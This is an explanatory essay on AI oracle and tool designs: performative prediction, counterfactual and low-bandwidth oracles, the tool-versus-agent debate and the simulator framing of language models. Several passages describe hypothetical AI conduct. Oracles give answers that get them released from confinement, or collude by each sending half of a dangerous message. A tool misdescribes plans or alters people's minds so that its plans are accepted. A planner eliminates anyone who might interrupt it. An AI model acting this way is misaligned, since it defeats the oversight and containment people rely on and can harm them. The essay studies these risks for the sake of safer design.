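The contrast weakens once the newspaper retrains the AI on new records, because the AI's own forecasts helped produce those records. If the AI starts by forecasting a 10% chance of a run, runs continue to happen 10% of the time, and retraining leaves the forecast at 10%. But suppose a bad autumn has pushed the forecast up to 60%. The newspaper prints this, readers panic, and nearly every new record contains a run. Retraining then moves the forecast to 99%, where it stays. Depositors are harmed even though nothing rewarded the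 AI for starting a panic.

Machine learning researchers study this loop under the name "performative prediction". Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model performatively stable if it is the best possible model for the data that its own use produces. Write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear when people use the model $\theta$. A stable model $\theta_{PS}$ then satisfies

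$$\theta_{PS}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}\big(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})\big),$$

where risk is the average loss. The data stay fixed while the formula compares other models on them. A performatively optimal model, by contrast, has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ. For the newspaper, 10% and 99% are both stable, but only 99% is optimal. An oracle that chooses by expected score goes straight to the optimal forecast, whereas repeated retraining settles on whichever stable forecast its starting point leads to.

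Stability is easy to check. The newspaper can collect new records, fit the best model to them, and see whether it beats the one already in use. But this check doesn't show whether a different prediction would have led to a better outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing we hear challenges what we already believe. If the newspaper prints 99% every week and sees a run nearly every week, its records contain no evidence that printing 10% would have kept the bank open.

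Finding a stable model can be much harder than checking one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the search is in general PPAD-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this obstacle by letting the system choose at random among several models. It proves that any "no-regret" learning method, meaning one that in the long run does about as well as the best single choice in hindsight, converges to a stable mixture. Earlier positive results needed strong assumptions about how people respond to the predictions, but this one needs none.

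This is a strong result about learning, but a stable mixture can be a poor source of information. Suppose the central bank rescues the bank only when the newspaper prints a forecast of 50% or more, and the chance of a run is 20% with a rescue and 80% without one. No single forecast can be accurate. If the newspaper picks at random between 49% and 50%, runs happen about half the time, so in hindsight the forecasts look about as good as any fixed number would have, even though the real chance each week was either 20% or 80%.

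### Hiding the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs for an oracle that can't gain from influencing its readers. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would get the highest possible reward for escaping from its box, and could give at least one answer that would eventually get it released. An ordinary oracle would then give such an answer, whatever the question was.

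Their "counterfactual oracle" gets a score only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the newspaper uses one. Each week it writes a forecast, and then a random draw, which it can't affect, decides what happens next. In 99 weeks out of 100, the newspaper shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and then prints the forecast. In the remaining week, nobody ever sees the forecast, and an automatic system waits to find out whether a run happens and scores the oracle accordingly. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. With $I_E$ equal to 1 when there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

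$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $F$ is what really happens, $o$ is the oracle's answer and $S$ is a proper scoring rule.

The oracle now gains nothing by starting a panic. Its reward is zero in any week when people can read its forecast, whatever they do, and it is scored only in weeks when the forecast isn't printed. If runs happen 10% of the time when the newspaper prints nothing, its best answer is 10%. It also gains nothing by escaping, because its reward is already settled by the time anyone reads an answer that could persuade them to open the box. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing causes. What happens in the actual world, where people read the answer, doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

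This protection has several drawbacks. An automatic system has to be able to check the answer against the real world. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work and the draw erases the reply, they still have to test the treatment for the oracle to learn anything about medicine. They also cannot put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might foresee this and describe a world in which people have read the second one's answer, which the design was supposed to rule out. Finally, the oracle learns only from erased answers, so if one in 100 is erased, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions.

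The answers also describe what would happen if nobody heard them. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company made its usual profit if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted profit if people did. So a company that would normally make 6 made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. The only public prediction that would have been correct for this company was 10.5, and nothing in the training pushed the network toward that number.

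People sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody saw the system's answer. Someone who asks about future dangers, for example, hopes to prevent them, so after a good warning the predicted danger should not happen. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and proposes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the model that the system uses for planning. Users always get an answer, although its quality presumably depends on how well that model represents a world without the answers.

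An oracle with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. Suppose the bank is in trouble, and there is a 60% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. The counterfactual oracle correctly answers 60%, the newspaper prints it, readers panic, and the chance rises to 99%. The oracle had no incentive to cause the panic, but an editor still has to consider how readers will react before printing the number.

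### Shortening the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", can choose only from a short list of answers that its owners consider safe. In the extreme case it can answer only "yes" or "no", which is unlikely to persuade anyone to release the system. For longer lists, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, but this requires guessing what a mind far more intelligent than ours could do with a few words.

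Because people read its answers, this oracle can handle questions that an automatic checker couldn't score. Suppose a charity wants to know which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. It can fund the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then later reward the oracle according to how much better its pick did. The charity's judgment of "better" can be entirely subjective.

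For the same reason, the oracle can still benefit from self-fulfilling answers. If the newspaper allows it to answer only "10%" or "99%", it answers "99%" and causes the run as before. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this design works worst on questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. The design suits questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The newspaper could combine the designs by adding erasures to the short list, but it would then need an automatic checker again.

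The oracle also has to care only about the reward for its current answer. If it cared about later rewards, it could send a dangerous message in instalments that are each harmless. Using several oracles raises the same problem. Suppose the owners think five bits, enough to pick one of 32 answers, is the most they can safely allow, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half before asking for the second, but if they can only check the two together, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets them both released.

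So the low-bandwidth design works best for questions that people can break into small pieces and check one at a time. A blueprint for an unfamiliar machine can rarely be handled this way, because it takes far more than five bits and a single part may mean little until someone has seen the rest. An owner who wanted an oracle mainly for its blueprints would have to give them up.

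## Would a powerful tool stay a tool?

Karnofsky believed that people could get the blueprints without building an agent or confining an oracle. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for assuming that any general AI would be an agent and never explaining why it couldn't be a tool.

### Two programs with the same first step

Karnofsky's tool and agent use the same calculation to find the best action, but the tool reports that action while the agent carries it out. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reproduces this part of his critique, adds that the calculation uses a fixed set of data and that the tool would also report the action's likely effects and other actions that score well.

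He argued that a tool isn't instructed to maximise anything, so nothing would lead a program like Google Maps to trick the driver. It might misread a request and rank a bad route first, but he called it a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting something.

He also said tools should be "our default picture" of how general AI would work, because nearly all existing software either ran as a tool or could easily do so. For example, IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead list its best guesses with a score for each. More tentatively, he suggested that intelligence consists of considering possible actions and scoring them. If programmers can separate those steps from carrying out an action, they can build a system that does only those steps.

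Some people had told him that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that it could recommend what to collect and let people decide, and that they could stop reviewing a kind of request once it had proved safe. This is sensible engineering, but it somewhat weakens the distinction between tools and agents, since each review that people drop makes the system a little more like an agent.

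### Explaining the plan

In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that the tool's instructions sound simple only because they are in English. He listed four abilities the program would need that nobody had explained how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting what each action would do, finding a good action without checking every possible one, and explaining its choice.

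The search alone requires a very capable system. According to Yudkowsky, computer scientists took about 30 years to write a program that could solve any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A planner that could beat them at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own code. Its answers would also depend partly on which plans its search method happened to find easily.

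Explaining the answer is harder still. Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, can recommend a pawn move, but the full answer to "Why?" is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to check for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. The owners would probably then ask for plans that people can understand, and the designers would need a way to score explanations.

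Yudkowsky used a reader's example to show how such a score could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the forecast came true. Scoring the tool by how good the outcome is, rather than by accuracy, would reward it for telling useful lies.

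In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise. He imagined a program that computes the best policy for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent, but has no code for carrying it out. The program would print the policy and answer questions about the policy's effects, using fixed methods that don't try to maximise anything. People would adjust the goal until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means.

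Yudkowsky answered that AIXI makes its predictions by combining a huge number of programs, which may represent the world in ways no person would recognise. Even with a more readable system, "What will this plan do?" is hard to answer, because any plan has far too many effects to list. If a plan would free up computer storage by deleting everyone's music, a tool that has no information about people valuing music might leave the deletion out of its answer.

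Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't think as he does either, yet its map lets him see what it predicts and roughly why. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor guide to more complex systems. His counterexample was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry combined 107 algorithms, so it was hard to tell why it recommended a film. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good interfaces for understanding its recommendations, and said he might look into it.

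### Good plans and persuasive advice

Stuart Armstrong took up the same problem in *Tools versus agents*. Suppose people ask an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first. A tool would list both, and people would choose the second. But real plans would look more like "fund this laboratory, email this politician", and people would have to rely on the tool's summary to know what the plans would do.

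Armstrong argued that the standard for a good summary then matters as much as an agent's goal would. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, the highest-scoring plan could be to alter their minds so that they agree. He also expected the tool to favour plans that people wouldn't stop. A plan to murder a long list of people one by one would score badly because people would abandon it after the first few deaths, but a plan could score well if its harm appeared only once it was too late to stop.

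Whether this happens depends on what the tool scores. Suppose plan A would do 100 units of good if people carried it out, but has only a 20% chance of being accepted. Plan B would do 80 units and has a 90% chance. Rejected plans do no good.

| What the tool shows | Good done if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Expected good from showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described honestly | 100 | 20% | 20 |
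| Plan B, described honestly | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| Plan A, described misleadingly | 100 | 95% | 95 |

If the tool ranks plans by how much good they would do once carried out, it puts plan A first, and misdescribing the plan would not raise its score. But if it ranks its own possible messages by what will happen after someone reads them, the misleading description comes first. The newspaper's oracle caused a bank run because its designers likewise scored each forecast by what happened after the newspaper printed it.

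One commenter under Armstrong's post defended Karnofsky on these grounds, saying that a tool aims only to report correctly which plans score highest. That seems to describe Karnofsky's proposal accurately. But designers can easily end up with the other kind of score. A company that trains its product on which recommendations users accept rewards persuasive messages, whether or not it means to.

Bostrom worried that a tool could also do harm before it reported anything. In a passage quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he describes software that plans its own search, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. A sufficiently capable version might find that the best plan begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt it. This is dangerous only if the search process can affect the outside world, so designers would have to confine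 the search as well as leave out the code that carries out the final answer.

Some readers objected that these arguments apply only to some of the systems Karnofsky had in mind. A commenter under Armstrong's post proposed a theorem prover that knows only some axioms, the statement to be proved, its own code and the idealised computer it runs on. It scores higher the faster it finds a proof, and its owners reset it after each problem. It could become very good at mathematics without learning that people exist. Another commenter replied that such a system would be useful but wouldn't change the world. Adding physics would let it solve engineering problems, and adding detailed knowledge of the Earth and its people could eventually make it dangerous. So safe tools may well be possible, but it is less clear whether the tools people most want would be safe.

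### A dangerous answer without a hidden motive

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, argues that a system can lead to disaster without having any goals. The essay describes a language model that has no wishes, keeps no memory between uses, and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it gives him a short program to run.

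The program prompts the same model for a list of ideas. For each idea, it prompts the model to write code to carry it out, then runs that code. The program is therefore a crude agent, with a goal and a way of acting on it. The model could suggest this agent without wanting one, because it only needed to recognise that running an AI in a loop is an effective way to get things done.

The owner reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac imagines what might have happened if he had. The code could have crashed, or merely placed a lot of unwanted orders. In the worst case, some of the generated programs would have added error handling, a shared database and ways to coordinate, and together grown into a self-improving system aimed at making paperclips. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at finding effective answers, because some very effective answers are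 dangerous and agents are an easy way to carry them out.

One commenter objected that the essay presents an intuition as an argument, and that agency and optimisation power are clearly not independent. The objection has some merit. The step from a short script to a self-improving civilisation of programs is fiction, and the script as printed misspells the variable meant to hold each idea. The owner's refusal also shows Karnofsky's safeguard working, since nothing happens until a person decides to act.

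The beginning of the story is much easier to believe than the end. A person who asks a capable tool for the most effective way to do something may well receive instructions for building an agent. Users can keep the system a tool by declining to follow such instructions, but each of them has to understand what the instructions would build.

### Why owners might want an agent

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that people will choose agents even when good tools are available. One reason is economic, since people rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver wants to reach her destination, and an investor wants a profit, which she can't make from a tip that expires in a few microseconds.

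A person in the loop also limits how much an owner gains from a faster machine. Suppose a program takes a minute to prepare a decision and a person takes another minute to approve it. Making the program 60 times faster cuts the total from 120 seconds to 61. Almost all the remaining delay comes from the person's approval, so the owner has a much stronger reason to remove her. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, which is too fast for firms to put many people in the loop, even though leaving them out makes failures harder to stop.

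Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", a human player and a chess program compete as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing, and people helped by choosing among its suggestions. Gwern writes that by around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

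Yudkowsky had made a similar point against Karnofsky's claim that most software works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval. We notice the programs that prompt us for decisions because they prompt us. Most code acts by itself, because getting human advice wouldn't be worth the trouble.

Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is a tool, and calls it a "secret agent". Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and their phones send back data about the result. He assumes that Google also constantly tests variations of Maps to see which ones people use most. If so, the company and its software together select what to show drivers based on how drivers respond. This combination resembles the thermostat and its designers, which together count as an agent in Kenton and colleagues' account.

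His YouTube example is clearer. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next, then began using reinforcement learning to account for what each recommendation led to later. The lead author of that work called it the product's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the new method could "lead the users toward a different state". The software still only displays suggestions, which the user has to click. But YouTube had started scoring its recommendations by their effects on people, and the results gave it a strong reason to continue.

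### Are agents also more intelligent?

Gwern's second argument is that agency makes a system better at thinking as well as acting. Suppose a program must find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". If it learns from random examples, it needs roughly 1,000 to locate the point to within a thousandth of the line's length. If it can choose which examples to ask about, it needs only about ten, because it can halve the remaining range each time.

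Gwern finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. A system can choose which part of a picture to examine, how long to work on a problem, or which experiment to run. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that never appeared in those games. A dataset of random robot arm movements might not contain a single successful grip, but a system that experiments can repeat movements that nearly worked.

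He adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only communicate, so it can do whatever a tool does and sometimes more. The proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also leaves out cost and safety, which could be reasons to prefer a tool even when an agent is more capable.

The argument about learning also uses "agency" very broadly. A program that decides which part of a photograph to examine is making a choice, but that choice gives it no reason to acquire money or resist being switched off. Instrumental convergence requires a goal about the outside world, and most of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside a calculation or a training process. His examples show that a good tool may make many decisions. They come closer to showing that it must be an agent when those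 decisions involve running experiments on the world, especially long ones.

### General ability from limited services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that AI systems will become extremely capable but denies that this ability has to belong to a single agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform limited tasks and together can do anything a general AI could.

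Translation is his main example of a limited task. An excellent translator might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and human psychology, but each job begins with a text and ends with its translation. Training that rewards quality and efficiency encourages the system to spend all its computation on the translation, so broad knowledge doesn't have to produce long-range plans.

The collection becomes general because developing new services is itself one of its services. If an airport wants a system that predicts queues, for example, some services could interpret the request and ask questions, while others design, train and test the new system. AI research consists of tasks that people now do, and AI can automate those tasks bit by bit as it improves. Progress can therefore speed up without any system rewriting itself.

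Drexler also answers Gwern's point about learning from action. Self-driving cars, which he is willing to call agents, act in the world but don't have to learn individually. If 1,000 cars pool their records, they gather experience 1,000 times as fast as one car could. Developers can use that experience to train an improved version, test it, and send it to every car. This separates learning from acting, so a car can benefit from experience without being able to redesign itself.

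He sides with Karnofsky on planning, arguing that developers can optimise a system to give good advice (ranking plans) without optimising it to get that advice accepted (ranking messages). But he concedes that competition may favour appealing messages anyway.

Drexler's weakest claim is that people would have remarkably little incentive to build risky, self-transforming agents, because limited services could provide the same value. But a limited service wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a program to make as much money as possible with no supervision. Drexler acknowledges that this case presents "particularly difficult problems". He also warns that services could start to behave like an agent when people connect them, and that there is "no bright line" between agents and other systems.

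### How the predictions turned out

By 2023, language models could do a wide range of tasks but mostly ran only when someone prompted them. Two replies in a forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, reached nearly opposite conclusions about who had been right.

One said that both sides had been fairly wrong. Single systems had become useful for many more things than supporters of tool AI would have predicted, yet they were "extremely non-agentic". This surprised the writer, who had expected so much general ability to require agency. After rereading Karnofsky, the writer thought his narrower claim, that general AI needn't be an agent, had held up well so far.

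The other reply said that AI was clearly heading towards the agents the Singularity Institute had worried about, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building them. It said this view would count as badly wrong if, in five years, the most general systems were still "basically autocomplete", unable to learn as they went or to take long series of actions without people, and a coordinated slowdown was not the reason.

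Those five years end in 2028, but companies already sell language models that take long series of actions without a person approving each one. Willison's 2026 definition of an agent, a language model that calls tools in a loop, describes an ordinary kind of product. So the second reply was the better forecast of what people would build.

Karnofsky was right that execution is often a separate step. Developers can still run a language model without giving it any way to act, and a company can offer the same model in a chat window and in a loop that lets it take actions. His prediction about the default was less accurate, because he underestimated how often people would want to add execution. Yudkowsky's examples from everyday software had suggested that they would.

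The record on Gwern's two arguments is also mixed. His economic argument looks strong, but there is evidence against the strongest version of his claim about intelligence. Base models acquired a surprising range of abilities by predicting text, without choosing their own data or acting on the world. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to make these models more capable, as he would have expected.

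In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model fitted the new reality "quite well", although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. His assessment is fair if a service is defined by what it does for a customer, since one general model can provide thousands of services, but it is less convincing if the safety of his proposal depends on building those services from separate, limited parts.

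### Could rules keep AI a tool?

If customers and competitors keep pushing developers towards agents, AI will remain a tool only where people deliberately keep it one. Karnofsky had already considered the objection that someone would build an agent to get ahead in a race for power. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to do this would also ignore any theory of how to build agents safely, since following it would slow the project down. He thought the right response was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

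Such measures would have to cover more than the AI model itself. The program in Veedrac's story has fewer than ten lines and needs only access to a capable model. A ban on training agents wouldn't prevent someone from putting a tool in a loop, so regulators would also have to control who can use the most capable models and what users can connect them to.

A rule that a person must approve every action would be easier to write, but people can follow it without exercising much control. Gwern describes signs that operational pressure was turning the human overseers of American military drones into rubber stamps. He also writes that the Pentagon had insisted it would never use fully autonomous drones, but that by 2019 its papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

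Commenters on Karnofsky's critique disagreed about whether any restriction could last. One compared a tools-only policy to asking the world's scientists not to build the atomic bomb. Another replied that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon meant to spread lasting fallout. But this commenter admitted that such weapons require massive infrastructure and political will, whereas an agent might require only knowledge once computers are powerful enough. Restrictions are therefore more practical while the most capable models still need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and which few organisations can afford.

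Competition is a much stronger objection to voluntary restraint than to a rule that binds everyone. A trading firm that waits for a person to approve each order will lose business to firms that don't. If an exchange makes every firm wait, none falls behind the others, although they all trade more slowly and may look for another exchange.

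## What is a simulator, and why was the category added?

People who argued about oracles, tools and agents mostly assumed that designers would build a powerful system for a purpose, such as answering questions or making plans. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, didn't fit this assumption because OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Janus noticed that the usual alignment concepts, such as an AI's goals or its attempts to escape a box, were hard to apply to it.

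*Simulators* considers whether GPT fits each existing type and gives a reason for rejecting each one. Janus uses "GPT" for any model of this design that has learned to predict the next fragment of text. The argument is about base models and may not apply after post-training.

### Why the older types didn't fit

A base model can write like an agent, for example by continuing a story about a bank robber with a sensible plan for the robbery. But it can just as easily write the guard who foils the plan, because it was trained only to predict what authors had written. Janus argues that GPT isn't an agent because no single goal accounts for its behaviour. AlphaGo always plays to win, so people can treat its policy and the player as the same thing, but GPT uses the same policy to write both the robber and the guard, sometimes within one scene.

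The training text gives a further reason. Some of the words GPT learns to predict record someone's attempt to reach a goal, but people often choose badly, and different people want incompatible things. Other words, such as the year in a date stamp, have little to do with anyone's goals. A model can learn a great deal from this text about how people pursue goals without being trained to pursue any particular one.

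Janus had seen no evidence that GPT is an agent whose goal is to predict text, or one that cares only about playing roles. If GPT had such a goal, and the goal were not just a description made up to fit its behaviour, GPT should try to make future text easier to predict, look for ways to become a better predictor, and resist being switched off.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a person who has to predict the text of a manuscript and might phone the librarian at Oxford to ask what is in it. GPT might be able to explain how to make that call, but it only calculates which word is likely to come next. The example is weak evidence by itself because a base model can't make phone calls, and the stronger argument is about what training rewards.

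GPT isn't an oracle, because it is trained to predict text rather than to give true answers, and the people who wrote its training text were often wrong. Suppose a prompt asks how long swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach. If most pages with that question repeat the myth that it stays there for seven years, "seven years" is a good prediction. GPT may also not answer at all. If the question looks like the first line of a quiz, the most likely continuation is another question.

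Janus rejects the label "tool" for GPT because janus defines a tool as something optimised for one specific task. People can use GPT to draft an essay or fix a program, but it wasn't trained specifically to do either. The objection depends on this narrow definition, though, and a base model seems to fit Bostrom's broader one fairly well.

A base model isn't a genie either, because it continues a command as it would any other text. When Alexander told a model of this kind to write a poem about trees, it did it badly. The command could easily be one item in a list of homework tasks, and then the next task is a better continuation than a poem. Alexander accepts that we could call GPT a genie for the single command "complete this text", but physics would then also be a genie for anyone whose only wish is that things obey physical law. The word no longer helps us predict anything if we use it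 that broadly.

Janus's last candidate is behavioural cloning, a machine learning method in which engineers record how a skilled person does something, such as flying a plane, and train a program to do the same. Janus agrees that GPT is a kind of clone, since it learns from records of what people wrote. But behavioural cloning is usually pictured as copying one person, whereas GPT's training text has a vast number of authors. Saying that the prompt selects which author to copy doesn't help much, because most prompts describe situations that never appeared in the training text. For example, the training text may not include a letter from Napoleon to his dentist about a cracked tooth, but GPT can still write one by combining what it has learned about Napoleon and about teeth.

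Janus also argues that a clone can outperform whoever it copies, contrary to what people tend to assume. One example is the Decision Transformer, which learns to predict actions from records that include how well things turned out. Janus writes that it learned from random sequences of actions and could still match the best systems of its kind when prompted with a good outcome. Random sequences contain some useful moves by luck, and the model can learn what those moves lead to. In janus's view, GPT similarly learns the rules by which written situations develop, and these rules cover many more situations than its training text does.

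Janus wanted a word for something that plays roles without implying that there is an actor behind the mask, and settled on "simulator".

### Predicting a move and winning a game

Training scores a base model by log loss, the same measure that the newspaper used for its forecasts of bank runs. The newspaper's forecasts changed the chance of a run, but the training text already exists, so an event's real probability $q$ stays the same whatever probability $p$ the model gives it. The slope of the expected loss $L$ is then

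$$\frac{dL}{dp}=-\frac{q}{p}+\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

which is zero only when $p=q$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives the true probability. Janus calls this target the simulation objective, because a model that reached it would match how often each thing really follows in the data.

A chess example shows how this differs from training a system to succeed. Suppose a position has come up many times in grandmaster games. There is a winning move, but it is hard to find, and grandmasters play it only 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, they play a natural-looking but flawed move.

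| System | Chance it gives the flawed move | Chance it gives the winning move | Expected log loss | Games it would win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the grandmasters | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Guesses evenly | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Bets on the commoner move | 99% | 1% | 1.85 | 1% |
| Trained to win | 1% | 99% | 2.77 | 99% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that each system picks its move according to these chances, the winning move always wins, and the flawed one always loses.

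The system trained to win is the best player in the table and the worst predictor. Its expected loss is $-0.6\ln 0.01-0.4\ln 0.99$, almost all of which comes from the 60% of games in which the grandmaster plays a move the system gave a 1% chance. The best predictor still has a loss of 0.67, because the position alone isn't enough to tell which move the grandmaster will choose. It could do better if the record included details such as how much time the grandmaster had left.

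The two chess systems would play the same moves in many positions. But further training would make one better at finding winning moves and the other better at reproducing grandmasters' moves, including their mistakes.

Maia, a chess network, is a real counterpart to the predictor. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced it in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They started from AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, and trained the same kind of network on games between people on the website Lichess. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, whereas Maia predicts the human player's move without searching.

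Maia predicted human moves much more accurately than either Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, or Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion at the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained nine versions of Maia, each on games by players in a narrow band of skill. Each version was most accurate for players near the band it was trained on.

This extra training is needed because weakening a chess engine that aims to win doesn't make it a good imitator of weak human players. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested Stockfish at 15 different search depths and found that the stronger versions were generally better at predicting people's moves, even when the people were relatively weak players. A shallow search apparently leads to different mistakes from the ones people make.

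The comparison with Leela isn't perfectly controlled, since McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg changed parts of the network's design as well as its training data. Their test also differs slightly from log loss. It counts how often a system's chosen move matches the human's, so in the 60–40 position the best strategy is to name the flawed move every time. To minimize log loss, a model must also get the 40% probability right.

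### From one prediction to a whole text

Janus's definition also requires that the model can run forward through time, so a single prediction isn't yet a simulation. To run the model forward, a program adds each move to the record of the game before the next prediction.

Suppose that after the flawed move, opponents find the right reply 70% of the time. A model that has learned both probabilities will generate the flawed move followed by the right reply in 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of its games, which is also how often this happens in real ones. The same holds for a text of any length. The probability of a text made of the fragments $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is

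$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

so a model that gets each step right also gets whole texts right, although training scored it only on the steps. The program does have to pick at random according to the probabilities. If it always took the likeliest move, it would play the flawed one every time, and its games would stop resembling the originals. Real models also get each step only approximately right, so errors can build up over a long text.

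For very short contexts, a model could find these probabilities by counting. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how to generate text by counting which letters tend to follow the last few. Counting doesn't work for a whole page, because almost every page is unique and has no earlier occurrences to count. The model has to learn regularities that also apply to pages it wasn't trained on.

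*How are simulators and agents related*, a post that discusses janus's idea, compares this to compressing a video of a falling apple. Someone with a program that simulates falling objects can recreate the video from just the first frame and the strength of gravity. A language model has far too little room to memorise all its training text, so it too benefits from learning general rules.

Janus compares the trained model to a law of physics. Conway's Game of Life may be the clearest example. In it, a simple rule decides which squares on a grid are on or off at the next step. Some arrangements of squares, called gliders, travel across the grid. The rule applies to every square at every step, while a glider can break up when it runs into something. In the same way, the simulator applies at every step of a text, while a simulacrum can vanish when the scene changes.

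When GPT continues a prompt with a wrong answer, the mistake is evidence about one simulated speaker in one text. A different opening might produce a speaker who gets it right. Similarly, a failed algebra exam is evidence about the student, not the laws of physics, because another student can pass under the same laws. Janus thinks many questions about GPT are ambiguous because they could be about the model or about a character it generates. The answer to "Is GPT an agent?", for example, can differ between the two.

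A weakness of the comparison is that the knowledge is kept in different places. A student who passes has the algebra in her own head, but a simulated student may begin as a single line, such as "Maria, who was top of her class, wrote:", and any algebra she uses has to come from the model. Janus acknowledges that laws and the things they govern play different roles in the two cases. So we can't treat the model as a neutral background the way we treat gravity, because it supplies most of what a character appears to know as well as limiting what the character can do.

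### One model, many goals

Janus calls the resulting claim the prediction orthogonality thesis. Under this thesis, a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any goals, with any degree of skill up to a limit set by the model's own power. The name comes from the older orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If agents of all these kinds are possible, and a good enough model can predict any of them, then one model can simulate them all.

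A model trained on chess writing might continue the games of a world champion, a beginner, or a father who is letting his daughter win. The father plans how to reach a goal, but his goal is to lose. A better predictor would imitate him more convincingly, perhaps by making his blunders look accidental. A model's skill limits how strong a player it can imitate, since it can't reliably predict a champion's best moves if it can't work them out. But a skilled model can still predict bad players.

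The thesis covers what a model can simulate, but not what it is likely to simulate, which depends on the prompt and on what was common in the training text. *How are simulators and agents related* offers two reasons to suspect that simulators tend to produce agents. Human writing is full of agents, and if a simulation runs for long enough, the patterns that survive may be the ones that keep themselves going. The first reason seems much stronger, since people with goals wrote most of the text that a language model learns from.

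The thesis also matters for judging whether a system is safe. WillPetillo (2025), in *Simulators vs Agents*, points out that an AI system might behave safely only because it is simulating something aligned, and could also produce deceptive characters. Good behaviour in one text is therefore limited evidence of how the system will behave in the next.

### Why prediction gives no incentive to seek power

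Janus also makes a safety argument about the simulator itself. Reinforcement learning can reward an action for what it leads to later, so it can reward a system for acquiring money or computers. Log loss does not reward a prediction for its consequences.

Suppose a model could make a story easier to predict by steering it towards a dull subject. Giving too much probability to the dull word would raise its log loss by 0.1, but the easier text that followed would lower it by 0.5. If training scored the model on text it had generated, steering would reduce its total loss. But in ordinary training the next context always comes from the original story, whatever the model predicted. Steering would add 0.1 to the loss and make no later text easier, so training discourages it. For the same reason, the newspaper's AI couldn't improve its score by forecasting a panic while it was learning from old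 records.

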